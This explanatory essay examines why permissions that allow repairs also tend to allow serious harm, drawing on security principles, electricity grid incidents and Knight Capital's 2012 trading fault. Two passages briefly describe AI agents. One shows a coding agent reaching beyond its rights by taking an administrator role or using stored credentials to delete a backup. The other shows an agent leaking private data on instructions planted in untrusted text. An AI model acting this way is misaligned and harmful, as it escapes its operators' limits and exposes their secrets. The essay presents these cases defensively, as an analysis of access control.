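# Why Useful Corrective Actions Tend to Require the Most Sensitive Permissions

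## Permissions, repairs and the reasons they may share the same access

In computer security, a permission is the right to perform a particular operation on a particular resource, such as reading a file or switching off a server. Organisations try to grant permissions sparingly, because most of them can be used to do damage as well as work. This is harder with people who repair systems. An engineer who has to revive a failed payment service may need to stop programs, overwrite data and redirect customers' traffic, and anyone with those powers could also take down a working payment service. The same pattern occurs in electricity grids, stock trading, digital currencies and the management of office laptops. It also occurs with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that choose and carry out their own steps, now that companies let them fix software.

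A corrective action is an operation meant to stop, limit or reverse a fault or an attack. Coupling is the degree to which the permissions that allow a repair also allow serious harm. When coupling is high, anyone given enough access to repair a system can also seriously damage it. High coupling may be unavoidable, or it may result from how people build systems.

### The vocabulary of access

Much of the vocabulary dates from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which describes how a computer with many users can keep them out of each other's data. In one example, an airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print passenger lists, but only for his own flights. Both rules are examples of permission scoping, which means limiting permissions by operation, target,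 amount, time or condition.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Applying the principle requires knowing what the job is. An airline knows what a reservation agent will do tomorrow but not what will break, so it can't determine the least set of privileges for the engineer on call until something has gone wrong and someone has identified the problem.

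Organisations often deal with this by granting generous permissions as standing access, which the holder keeps even when not using it. The alternative, just-in-time access, is granted on request and withdrawn after a short period. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two measures of the surplus. In one vendor's analysis, cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions. In a count of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% held more permissions than they needed.

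A list of someone's permissions can understate what that person can do. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could get at file X. Checking O'Hara's permission on the file is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the list of people who can open it, or change who may edit that list, and so on upwards. Effective authority is everything a person or program can in fact cause, including through credentials (such as passwords and keys) and tools within reach. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has no right to delete a backup. The agent might take on an administrator's role, edit the policy that defines who may do what, retrieve an administrator's stored credential, or ask an unrestricted helper service to delete the backup. Effective authority also determines the blast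 radius, which is how much damage one wrong or malicious operation can do. Jarmak points out that a warning in the agent's instructions does not reduce that authority.

Organisations can require multi-party approval for permissions that are too dangerous to give to one person but too useful to abolish. The operation then runs only after a second person, or a set number of people, agree. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle separation of privilege. Their examples are a bank deposit box with two keys and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. One person's mistake or treachery is then not enough to trigger the operation. However, waiting for approval can delay an urgent repair, especially at night when the second person may be hard to reach.

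### A strong claim, a weak claim and a rival

The claim that repair access allows serious harm has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that any permissions sufficient to fix a system are also sufficient to wreck it, however clever the design. The weak version is that repair access usually allows serious harm, given how people build systems, so it could stop being true if they built them differently.

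A rival view accepts the weak claim but attributes the link to crude interfaces, an interface being the set of operations a system offers to outsiders. The engineer who needed to restart one program received an administrator's password because the system offered nothing narrower. On this view, offering a narrower operation would remove most of the danger. An early example of this approach is Saltzer and Schroeder's protected subsystem, a collection of programs that alone can touch certain data and that everyone else can call only at fixed entry points. Its builder can program any rule into those entry points, such as requiring two users to agree before a file changes. Credential brokers, which check a request and carry it out for the requester, and capability tokens, which name the operations they permit, serve the same purpose.

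Some of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the strong claim. It could mean that no fault can be repaired with a safe permission. This is very hard to defend, since a single counterexample refutes it and counterexamples are easy to find. For example, a button that restarts a stuck print server fixes the server and can do little else. The claim could also mean that no safe set of permissions, chosen in advance, can repair every fault. This is much more plausible. It could be true even if every past fault turned out to have a narrow, harmless fix, because nobody knew beforehand which fix to permit.

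### Four sources of coupling

At least four things could make a repair permission dangerous, and they differ in how far better design could remove them.

One reason is that the same operation can help or harm, depending on the circumstances. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined serious incidents at Microsoft, including one in which a malicious user had got round the limit on batch size. Engineers responded in part by blocking that user. This was a repair, but the same command used against a paying customer would cause what Saltzer and Schroeder call unauthorised denial of use, one of their three basic kinds of security violation. A permission check compares the requester, the operation and the target with a rule, but none of these determines whether the user deserves to be blocked.

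Another reason is that people don't know in advance what will break. Chen and colleagues found that engineers ended 22.4% of the incidents with what the study calls ad-hoc fixes, improvised steps specific to the situation. In a comparison group from Microsoft's other cloud services, the share was 54.7%. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, explains why automatic recovery from attacks is difficult, and its explanation may partly account for these improvised fixes too. Every program has its own logic and its own list of functions that are safe to repair, so a recovery strategy that works for one application does not carry over to the next. Choosing the right repair means working out what the program was trying to do and which data the attack corrupted. A manager who must set permissions months before a fault occurs therefore has good reason to include many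 of them.

Repairs often happen when normal checks have failed or stand in the way. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, because a mistake in the mechanism then tends to end in refusal, which they regard as safe. Refusal protects the data, but if the service that verifies staff identities goes down, it also keeps out the engineer trying to fix that service and prolongs the outage. Break-glass access addresses this by letting engineers bypass the usual checks in an emergency, while leaving a record for later review. Time pressure also leads engineers to avoid the usual process. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but only 7.6% ended with a code fix, because writing a fix and taking it through testing and release is slow and engineers preferred something faster.

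Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires an authority check on every access to every object, and they explicitly extend it to recovery and maintenance. A designer can partly meet this requirement by giving the emergency route a separate check. But that check can also fail, and somebody has to be able to repair it.

The remaining source is bundling, where an interface ties the operation that a repair needs to others that it does not need. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (a project's store of code) that its user can reach. Summarising one project's open issues takes only two read-only tools. Fixing a failing build requires write access, but only to that project, and the assistant can reach the other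 repositories because this type of token covers them all. Jarmak describes the same problem in command-line programs that issue both harmless reads and destructive requests. The remedy there is to give the two separate permissions. Where a platform offers only coarse permissions, an operator can put a typed service in front of it, which is a small program that accepts only certain well-defined requests.

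Of the four, only bundling is plainly accidental, because the repair still works when the bundle is split. Careful design can reduce the other three, but each is partly inherent in the repair. The rival view is therefore right about bundling, but it is unclear how much of the coupling in real systems bundling accounts for. The figures on unused permissions do not resolve this, because a permission that an engineer has never used may be unnecessary or may be needed for a fault that has not happened yet, and the two look the same in a log.

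### A small model of repair and harm

The danger is easier to see in a small model. A state is a full description of the system at one moment, and an operation is anything that moves the system from one state to another. Some states are healthy, and some are seriously harmful, meaning much worse than the fault under repair. P is the set of operations a person has permission to perform, and s is the state in which the fault has left the system. The reachable set, R(P, s), contains every state the person can bring about from s by using the operations in P, in any order and as often as they like.

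R(P, s) is the set of states reachable from the faulty state s using permissions P. P can repair the fault if R(P, s) contains at least one healthy state, and P is dangerous if R(P, s) contains at least one seriously harmful state. The strong claim is that every P that can repair a given fault is also dangerous.

Suppose a system has one setting with 1,000 possible values. A bad change has left it at 7. The correct value is 310, and 50 of the others would do lasting damage, perhaps by switching off a security check or deleting records too early. An engineer with unrestricted write access can choose any value, including 310 and the 50 damaging ones. A rule that permitted only the correct value would have to specify it, and a system that already had that value could make the repair without the engineer. If the designers know only that nothing above 900 is ever right, they can forbid that range.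 If 40 of the damaging values lie there, the engineer can still choose the other 10.

If a single fixed-target operation, "restore the previous value", replaces free write access, and the setting was 310 before the bad change, the reachable set is {7, 310}. The repair works and all 50 damaging values are out of reach. The engineer doesn't have to know the right value, and the rule doesn't have to contain it, because the system recorded that value while working properly. Returning a system to an earlier recorded state is called a rollback, and it is a counterexample to the strong claim when that claim is applied to each fault separately.

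The counterexample depends on two conditions. "Previous" has to mean one fixed thing. If each use steps one change further back, the holder can reach every value in the setting's history, including values that someone abandoned for good reason. The holder must also be unable to write to the record of previous values. Otherwise O'Hara's question applies again, because the holder can set any value by writing it to the record and then restoring it. More generally, two operations together can reach states that neither reaches alone. Parkinson and colleagues discuss such a combination in AI agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a channel to the outside world. Together, these three let an agent leak secrets on a stranger's instructions.

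The fixed-target operation also repairs fewer faults. It cannot fix a setting that was once right but became wrong as traffic grew. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how software teams respond to incidents, describes rollback as a blunt tool that may undo more than the defect and does not restore all of a system's stored data. In one incident, rolling back was safe and easy because the release contained only a change to the rate of logging. It would have been harder if the release had included many other changes. Rollback helped resolve five of the study's incidents, while in seven the team deployed a fix for the defect. In another incident, a configuration change had sent a service more traffic than it could handle, and the responders gave the service more capacity.

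A program that is running again may not be healthy. *Rising From the Ashes* describes a repair that lets a program continue past a flaw an attacker has exploited. If the repair also lets the attacker past an authorisation check, it is worse than a crash.

In the model, the usual controls limit access in different ways. Permission scoping removes states from the reachable set. Multi-party approval shrinks the set for each person acting alone, but not for two people acting together. Just-in-time access keeps the set the same but shortens the time during which anyone can reach the states in it.

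### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety, a well-known theorem, appears to support the strong claim. W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics (the study of regulation and control), published it in 1956 in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He begins with a game between D, who stands for disturbances, and R, the regulator. D picks a row of a table, then R sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R tries to get the outcome labelled *a*.

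| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R needs all three columns to do this because no column contains the same outcome twice. Ashby proves that in any table with this property, with r rows and c columns, R cannot keep the number of different outcomes below r/c. To get the same outcome in every row, R must use a new column for each row. After c rows, no unused columns remain, so the next row produces a different outcome. Nine disturbances and three responses therefore leave at least three different outcomes. If variety is the number of distinct possibilities, measured as a logarithm, then the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

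Applied to repair, Ashby's law means that if every fault needs its own response, a person with few operations must leave many faults unrepaired. This doesn't imply that repairing many faults requires dangerous operations, because the law limits only how few distinct responses a regulator can have, not how dangerous they are. A thousand restore buttons for a thousand settings provide plenty of variety and may not include one that can do serious harm, while a single "erase everything" command can do serious harm but provides almost no variety.

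Ashby's tables show the gap well. In the table above, R can force b or c as easily as a, and Ashby remarks that R has complete control of the outcome. If c stands for a catastrophe, the same power lets R repair or destroy. The next table in the book gives D five moves and R four columns, α to δ, and its cells contain only a, b and d. Every row contains an a, so R can again force a every time, but it can never force c. If c is the catastrophe, R has full power to repair and no power to destroy. If d is the catastrophe instead, R can always force it too, since every row contains a d. Whether the power to repair is also the power to destroy depends on which outcomes the designer has allowed into the table, not on the number of rows and columns.

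The larger table also breaks the condition on which the law rests. Its γ column contains *a* four times, so one response handles disturbances 1 to 4 and only 5 needs a different one. Rollback works the same way, because it remedies hundreds of different bad changes to a setting. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn object on related grounds to the popular version of the law, which says that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. They argue that this version does not hold in general because it leaves out buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances. Their example is a bacterium that survives in a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Cloud services have buffering too. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 19.7% of the incidents ended because the service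 recovered by itself, for example through automatic retries.

The law still constrains repairers when different faults need different responses and nothing absorbs those faults. Somebody then has to be able to take many different actions, which is a reason to expect broad grants of permission. Whether a broad grant is dangerous depends on which permissions it includes.

### One hundred faults

The following example uses invented numbers to compare repair and harm. A service runs in two regions, A and B, and all customer traffic goes to one region at a time. A region cannot serve customers while it restarts. The service has the setting from the earlier model, with 1,000 possible values, 50 of which do lasting damage. In a year it has 100 faults. An engineer fixes 60 by rolling back the last change and 25 by restarting one region or shifting traffic to the other. The remaining 15 require unrestricted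 write access to the setting, because the right value is one it has never held.

With rollback alone, the setting can take its current or previous value, which gives two reachable states, neither worse than the fault. Restarts and traffic shifts allow traffic to go to either of two regions, each of which can be up or restarting, so the total rises to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. In half of these, traffic goes to a restarting region, causing an outage that lasts until the restart ends. Free write access allows 1,000 values of the setting instead of two, which raises the total to 8,000 states.

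| Permissions held | Faults repaired (of 100) | States reachable | Temporary outage only | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 60 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollback, restart, traffic shift | 85 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| All of these and free write access | 100 | 8,000 | 3,800 | 400 |

Only the permission that repairs the last 15 faults can cause lasting damage. An organisation that gives its on-call engineers the permissions in the middle row covers 85 faults in 100 at the risk of some short outages, and can keep a slower, more closely watched procedure for the rest. The strong claim is false for most of the individual faults on this list, but it holds for the list as a whole as long as free write access is the only way to deal with the last 15.

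Risk depends on intent as well as on the number of damaging states. An engineer who types an arbitrary value into the setting has a 5% chance of doing lasting damage, because 50 of the 1,000 possible values are damaging. An attacker with the same permission can choose a damaging value on purpose, and needs only one. Cutting the damaging values from 50 to 10 would therefore make accidental damage much less likely but do almost nothing to stop an attacker. The middle row assumes that a restart loses nothing. If the regions keep unsaved orders in memory, someone who can only restart them can do lasting damage too.

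The invented 60/25/15 split probably overstates how many incidents narrow permissions can resolve. Among the Microsoft incidents, Chen and colleagues attribute 15.2% of resolutions to rollback, 3.1% to restarting or rebuilding a component and 2.7% to moving traffic elsewhere, or 21.0% in all. That is about 30% of the cases in which Microsoft's own engineers had to act, excluding incidents that resolved themselves and the 10.0% that customers or partners fixed on their side. The share in the invented example was 85%. A designer could also list adding capacity (6.3%), adding or disabling features (7.6%) and raising configured limits (5.4%) in advance, which would bring the share to about 57%. Code fixes and improvised fixes make up the other 43%. These figures cover one company's high-severity incidents in a new kind of service. Improvised fixes make up a much larger share in its other cloud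 services, which suggests that a fixed list of operations would cover even less there.

Engineers who improvised a repair did not necessarily need unlimited access. In the batch-size incident they blocked one user, switched on a validation check and enforced a maximum. In other incidents, where a single user's request had overloaded a service, they temporarily limited that user's request rate. A designer could offer each of these narrow operations as a separate permission, with limits on targets and amounts. The engineers improvised only in choosing and combining them. The share of repairs that require free write access is therefore likely to be well under 43%, though the study's categories don't show how far under. Narrow permissions still leave room for error, since an engineer who can only block one user at a time can block the wrong one.

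## Circuit breakers and remote disconnection in electricity grids

In an electricity grid, even a narrow permission can allow great harm. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt a large current, and opening one cuts off everything that draws power through it. Someone whose only permission is to open and close breakers can't read files, change passwords or install software, but may be able to black out a city.

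### Why operators cut off customers

Grids store very little energy, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use from one second to the next. Operators monitor this balance through frequency, as INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, explained in May 2025. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, and the target in European grids is 50 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators make up the difference from their momentum and slow down, so the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage. That deepens the shortage, and the whole grid can collapse. Load shedding prevents this by disconnecting some customers so that the rest can keep their supply.

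When generation is suddenly lost, there may be very little time to disconnect load. Inertia, H, is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning generators could supply their full rated output. If a fraction x of that output is lost and nothing else responds, the frequency of a 50 Hz grid starts to fall at 50x/(2H) hertz per second. The Spanish government's 2025 report on that year's Iberian blackout puts Spain's inertia at 2.3 seconds before the event. At that level, losing a tenth of the output would lower the frequency by about 1.1 Hz per second. The frequency would pass 49 Hz in under a second and, after about 2.3 seconds, reach 47.5 Hz, below which Spain's rules no longer require generators to stay connected. Reserves and imports slow the fall in practice, but a large shortage still leaves no time for anyone to request access.

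Load shedding harms the customers it disconnects. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* mentions a frequency event in August 2019 that disconnected over 1 million customers in Britain for nearly an hour. An attacker who opened the same breakers would have caused those customers the same loss. The physical operation is identical in both cases, and whether it is a repair depends only on the state of the grid.

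### The 2015 attack in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government's account, gives this figure, as does an industry analysis by SANS and E-ISAC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* puts it at more than 230,000 and says the outage lasted up to six hours in some areas. The US investigators relied on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations and could not review the technical evidence themselves. The US government has since attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

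According to CISA, several people outside the companies operated the breakers through existing remote-access and control software. The companies believed that the intruders had obtained legitimate credentials beforehand. If so, the control systems received permitted commands from authorized accounts. A list of permissions would have shown that only employees could open breakers, but in practice anyone with their credentials could.

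An open breaker can easily be closed again. The intruders made this harder by erasing software on some of the companies' computers and disabling devices that linked substations to the control rooms. They also scheduled the backup power for some servers to switch off. CISA's investigators concluded that the intruders took these steps to try to hinder efforts to restore power. The companies were still working under constraints after the power returned.

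CISA recommends that remote access be time-limited, under the operator's control and similar in procedure to "lock out, tag out", an industrial practice in which a worker locks a machine's switch so that nobody can start the machine until the worker removes the lock. This amounts to just-in-time access, which works better for an equipment supplier who connects occasionally than for a control room that may have to open a breaker at any moment. For people who only need to monitor the grid, CISA recommends hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and advises against relying on a "read only" software setting, which an intruder might be able to change.

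### The off switch in smart meters

Five years before the attack, Anderson and Fuloria (2010) warned in *Who Controls the off Switch?* that energy companies were about to put a remote off switch in hundreds of millions of homes. Smart meters report a customer's consumption automatically, and many can also cut the supply on command. The switch was mainly meant to move customers with unpaid bills to a prepayment tariff. It would also support cheaper tariffs for customers who accept interruptions, and rolling power cuts during shortages.

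Anderson and Fuloria argue that cutting off a country's electricity is the ideal attack because almost everything else soon stops too. Before smart meters, an attacker had to target power stations, transmission lines or distribution equipment, which companies were defending increasingly well. With smart meters, anyone who controlled the disconnection commands, the meters' software updates and the cryptographic keys that authenticate both could switch off homes directly. Anderson and Fuloria called this combination a new strategic vulnerability.

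The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010) reported that Britain planned to install 47 million gas and electricity meters in 26 million homes. If each home drew one kilowatt, switching off one in ten would remove 2,600 megawatts (MW) of demand at once. The grid's frequency would jump, which could disturb the supply to homes that were still connected. A faulty software update could have the same effect without an attacker.

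The Ukrainian attack supports only part of this argument. It confirmed that attackers will cut off the public's electricity when they can. But the attackers in Ukraine used the distribution companies' control systems and did not need smart meters. Those systems were one of the older routes that Anderson and Fuloria had described as increasingly well defended.

Much of the danger in the meters arises because they all accept the same kind of command and a central system can send it to every one of them. That system can therefore switch off every home in the country at once, which neither collecting unpaid bills nor rolling power cuts requires. A company dealing with an unpaid bill has to reach one home and can usually wait a day. Rolling power cuts affect many homes, but operators can carry them out by opening breakers at substations.

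The Register mentions two of the safeguards that Anderson and Fuloria proposed, local override and shared control. A local override would let someone at the meter restore the supply despite a remote command. This would limit how long an attack lasted, but if customers could use the override freely, those who had not paid could also restore their supply. Shared control would require more than one party to approve a command. The resulting delay would matter little for an unpaid bill or a planned power cut, but it would make the meters too slow to use against a sudden fall in frequency. The timing of safeguards also matters, because the security company IOActive, which found weak authentication and missing encryption in smart meter systems, warned that fixing such problems after installation would probably cost too much.

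### Relays that respond to frequency

Grids can shed load in a sudden shortage without giving anyone remote permission to do it. They use relays, which measure conditions on the grid and open a breaker when those conditions cross a threshold. According to the Spanish government's report, when the frequency falls to 49.5 Hz, Spain's relays first disconnect the pumps that store energy by moving water uphill. If the frequency keeps falling, they disconnect customers in six steps between 49 and 48 Hz. Each relay can measure the frequency locally, so it needs no instruction from a control room.

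The relay's rule also depends on the state of the grid, which an ordinary permission check does not take into account. At 50 Hz the relay leaves the breaker closed, so an attacker who wants it to open has to cause a real shortage or tamper with the relay. Limiting the permission by condition in this way makes disconnection available only when it is likely to help.

Somebody still has to set the thresholds, and anyone who could raise them above 50 Hz on many relays at once could cause a blackout. But nobody needs to change thresholds during an emergency, so an organisation can protect the permission to change them with slow approvals or require a visit to the substation. It could not do this with a permission that operators need within seconds. If the relay's breaker also accepts remote commands for maintenance, an intruder could still use those commands.

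Relays of this kind disconnected pumps and then customers in Spain and Portugal in July 2021, when the Iberian Peninsula's grid separated from the rest of Europe's. Shortly before, Spain had been importing 2,451 MW from France, according to the official report by ENTSO-E (2021), the association of European transmission operators. *Separation of the Iberian Peninsula from the UCTE System*, by the frequency-measurement company Gridradar, reports lows of 48.66 Hz in northern Spain and 48.99 Hz in Málaga. Both are below the 49 Hz at which Spain's relays began disconnecting customers in 2025. The peninsula had no general blackout, and operators reconnected it to the European grid.

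### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, automatic load shedding operated in Spain and Portugal but did not prevent either grid from collapsing. Digital Substation reported that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the demand on their mainland grids. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. According to The Sun Malaysia, ENTSO-E's board chair said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack.

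The underlying fault was that the voltage, roughly the electrical pressure on the lines, rose too high. Equipment lowers the voltage when it absorbs reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Spain's solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so when a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing any. The lines also carried less power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. The timeline below combines the Spanish government's report, the slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and a summary in Power Magazine.

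| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The first step of customer load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
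| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The first three losses add up to 2,010 MW, less than 8% of Spain's demand. Load shedding is meant for shortages of generation and could normally handle one of that size. But disconnecting customers leaves the lines even more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. The Spanish government's report concludes that load shedding worked as designed and probably made the overvoltage worse. At 12:33:23, after the frequency had passed the last shedding threshold, instruments still recorded voltages more than 20% above normal.

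Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, found that load shedding activated correctly in the transmission grid, though it lacked the information to judge shedding in the local distribution networks. It added that the grid's defence systems could not contain this kind of incident. ENTSO-E's panel also found that the automatic defences activated but could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage.

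The relays had no malicious instructions or excess permissions. Their designers had assumed that a falling frequency meant a shortage that disconnecting customers would fix, which was not true that day. A human operator with full authority over the same breakers might have noticed this, but at most three seconds passed between the start of the frequency collapse and the disconnection of the lines to France. An automatic rule removes the need to trust an operator during an emergency, but its designers have to anticipate that emergency.

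Automatic protection also helped to cause the blackout. The Granada loss began when a protective device disconnected an installation that several power plants shared. Its owner told the Spanish government's investigators that the device was correctly set and worked properly. The investigators found that it seemed to disconnect immediately at about 10% above normal voltage, although the rules required the plants behind it to withstand such a rise for a set time. The recordings they received showed no voltage more than 8% above normal at that moment, which could mean that the device disconnected too early. ENTSO-E's panel found many protection settings across Spain that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Spreading authority over many local devices limits what an intruder can do with one credential, but a single rise in voltage can still set off many of the devices.

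Spanish operators had permission to connect more shunt reactors, which might have helped. Shunt reactors absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage, and the operators switched them manually. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors earlier because voltage dipped during two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across the grid, and they could not reconnect the rest in time. Their other measures against the oscillations, including lower exports to France, worked but raised the voltage, although it stayed within operating limits. Tighter or looser permissions would have changed little. ENTSO-E's panel recommends updating the automatic defences to handle fast voltage changes.

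### Restoring power and losing remote control

Relays are much less useful once the grid has lost power. To restore it, operators have to reconnect customers in stages, with enough generation for each stage, because closing a breaker too early can black out the part they have just restored. The Spanish government reports that several distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely even after voltage had returned. Crews had to travel to them, which delayed restoration. A grid without remote control of its breakers would be harder to attack from a distance, but crews would have to travel to substations after every blackout.

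Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure* describes attacks on more than 30 renewable energy sites in Poland in December 2025, during severe winter weather. The attackers disabled communications and remote control at multiple sites, but electricity and heat supplies continued. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team, explains that the affected substations connect renewable farms to the grid. They are usually unstaffed, and the grid operator monitors and controls the farms through them. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed in August that the December campaign had also targeted a second combined heat and power plant.

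Customers in Ukraine lost power because intruders used the controls to open breakers. When attackers in Poland disabled the controls, the supply continued, which suggests that a site can safely lose its remote connection for a while if its equipment keeps running. Until the connection is restored, however, the grid operator cannot disconnect the site remotely if it develops a fault.

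## Knight Capital and the power to stop trading

Disconnecting a stock-trading firm from the exchanges usually does much less harm than opening a circuit breaker, which harms the customers behind it even when it saves the rest of the grid. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage firm Knight Capital could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars by disconnecting promptly. Its staff instead tried to repair the faulty software while it was still trading, and one of their repairs made the problem worse.

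The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

At the time, Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each.

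The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Knight intended the code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that told SMARS to run that function.

Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if activated, no matter how many shares it had already traded.

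Technicians began installing the new code on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July. One of them missed a server, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened.

Trading began at 9:30. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, having sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of the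 trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

The SEC put the loss at over $460 million. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported the company's own figure of $461.1 million. That is about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

### A rollback that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so flagged orders now activated it there too. If the eight servers shared these orders equally, the share going to Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them. The SEC did not estimate how much this added to the loss.

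The order does not explain why the staff chose this repair, but a common first response is to undo the latest change, which here was the new code. The new code was working, and the fault was that one server didn't have it.

The repair was a kind of rollback, which looked safe in the earlier example of a single setting. It failed at Knight because the staff reversed only part of the change. The old software had been harmless for years because nothing activated it. Now orders were arriving with the flag that activated it, and removing the new code didn't stop them. Restoring an earlier version is safe only if that version still works with the rest of the system.

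Narrower permissions would not have prevented this mistake, because an engineer who could only remove the latest version could still have made it. Multi-party approval might have helped, but only if the second person had diagnosed the fault correctly. A second check would have been much easier during the original installation, when the second person would only have had to confirm that all eight servers had the new code. The SEC concluded that this check could have averted the event.

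### Stopping, repairing and unwinding

Knight needed three corrective actions, and each required a different permission. In the table below, "production software" means the software that handles real orders.

| Permission | Helpful use at Knight | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new orders | Disconnect SMARS from the exchanges | Interrupts legitimate trading |
| Change production software | Install the missing code on the eighth server | Can make the system send any orders at all |
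| Unwind positions | Sell the unwanted shares and buy back those sold short | Can trade at ruinous prices or build up new positions |

Disconnecting the whole firm would also have required the least knowledge, because staff would have needed to know only that something was badly wrong. At first, switching off the eighth server would have been enough, but staff would have had to know which server was at fault. They could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from, because the unwanted shares accumulated in an account that held positions from several sources. However, disconnecting the firm would have interrupted the largest amount of legitimate trading, since SMARS carried about 1% of US share trading and Knight as a whole about 10%.

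A stop would have left Knight with the positions it had already built up. If those positions grew at a constant rate, stopping after five minutes would have left about $740 million of them and a loss of roughly $50 million. Both figures would have been lower if the mistaken repair made the positions grow faster. Like a freeze on stolen assets or an emergency stop for an AI agent, disconnection prevents further harm but doesn't reverse what has already happened. In terms of the earlier model, once the unwanted positions existed, Knight could not have reached a healthy state with only the permission to stop.

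The exchange identified irregular trading in 148 stocks but reversed trades in only six of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. Knight had to unwind the rest through further trades. Popper (2012) reported in The New York Times that Knight announced an early loss figure of $440 million after selling the shares it had bought by accident.

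Whoever unwinds positions like these has to place very large orders in many stocks and choose the prices and timing. Allowing only trades that shrink an existing position would prevent new ones from building up, but the trader could still sell too fast and drive the price down, or sell cheaply to an accomplice. Unwinding therefore requires nearly the full power to trade, which is the same power that caused the damage.

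### The US market access rule

When the fault occurred, American brokers were already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and Knight had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. It must also restrict use of its trading systems to people and accounts it has authorised. The financial limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

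The rule also covers customers who trade through a broker's connection. According to *Market Access*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, the rule effectively banned "naked" access, in which customers' orders reached an exchange without first passing through the broker's checks.

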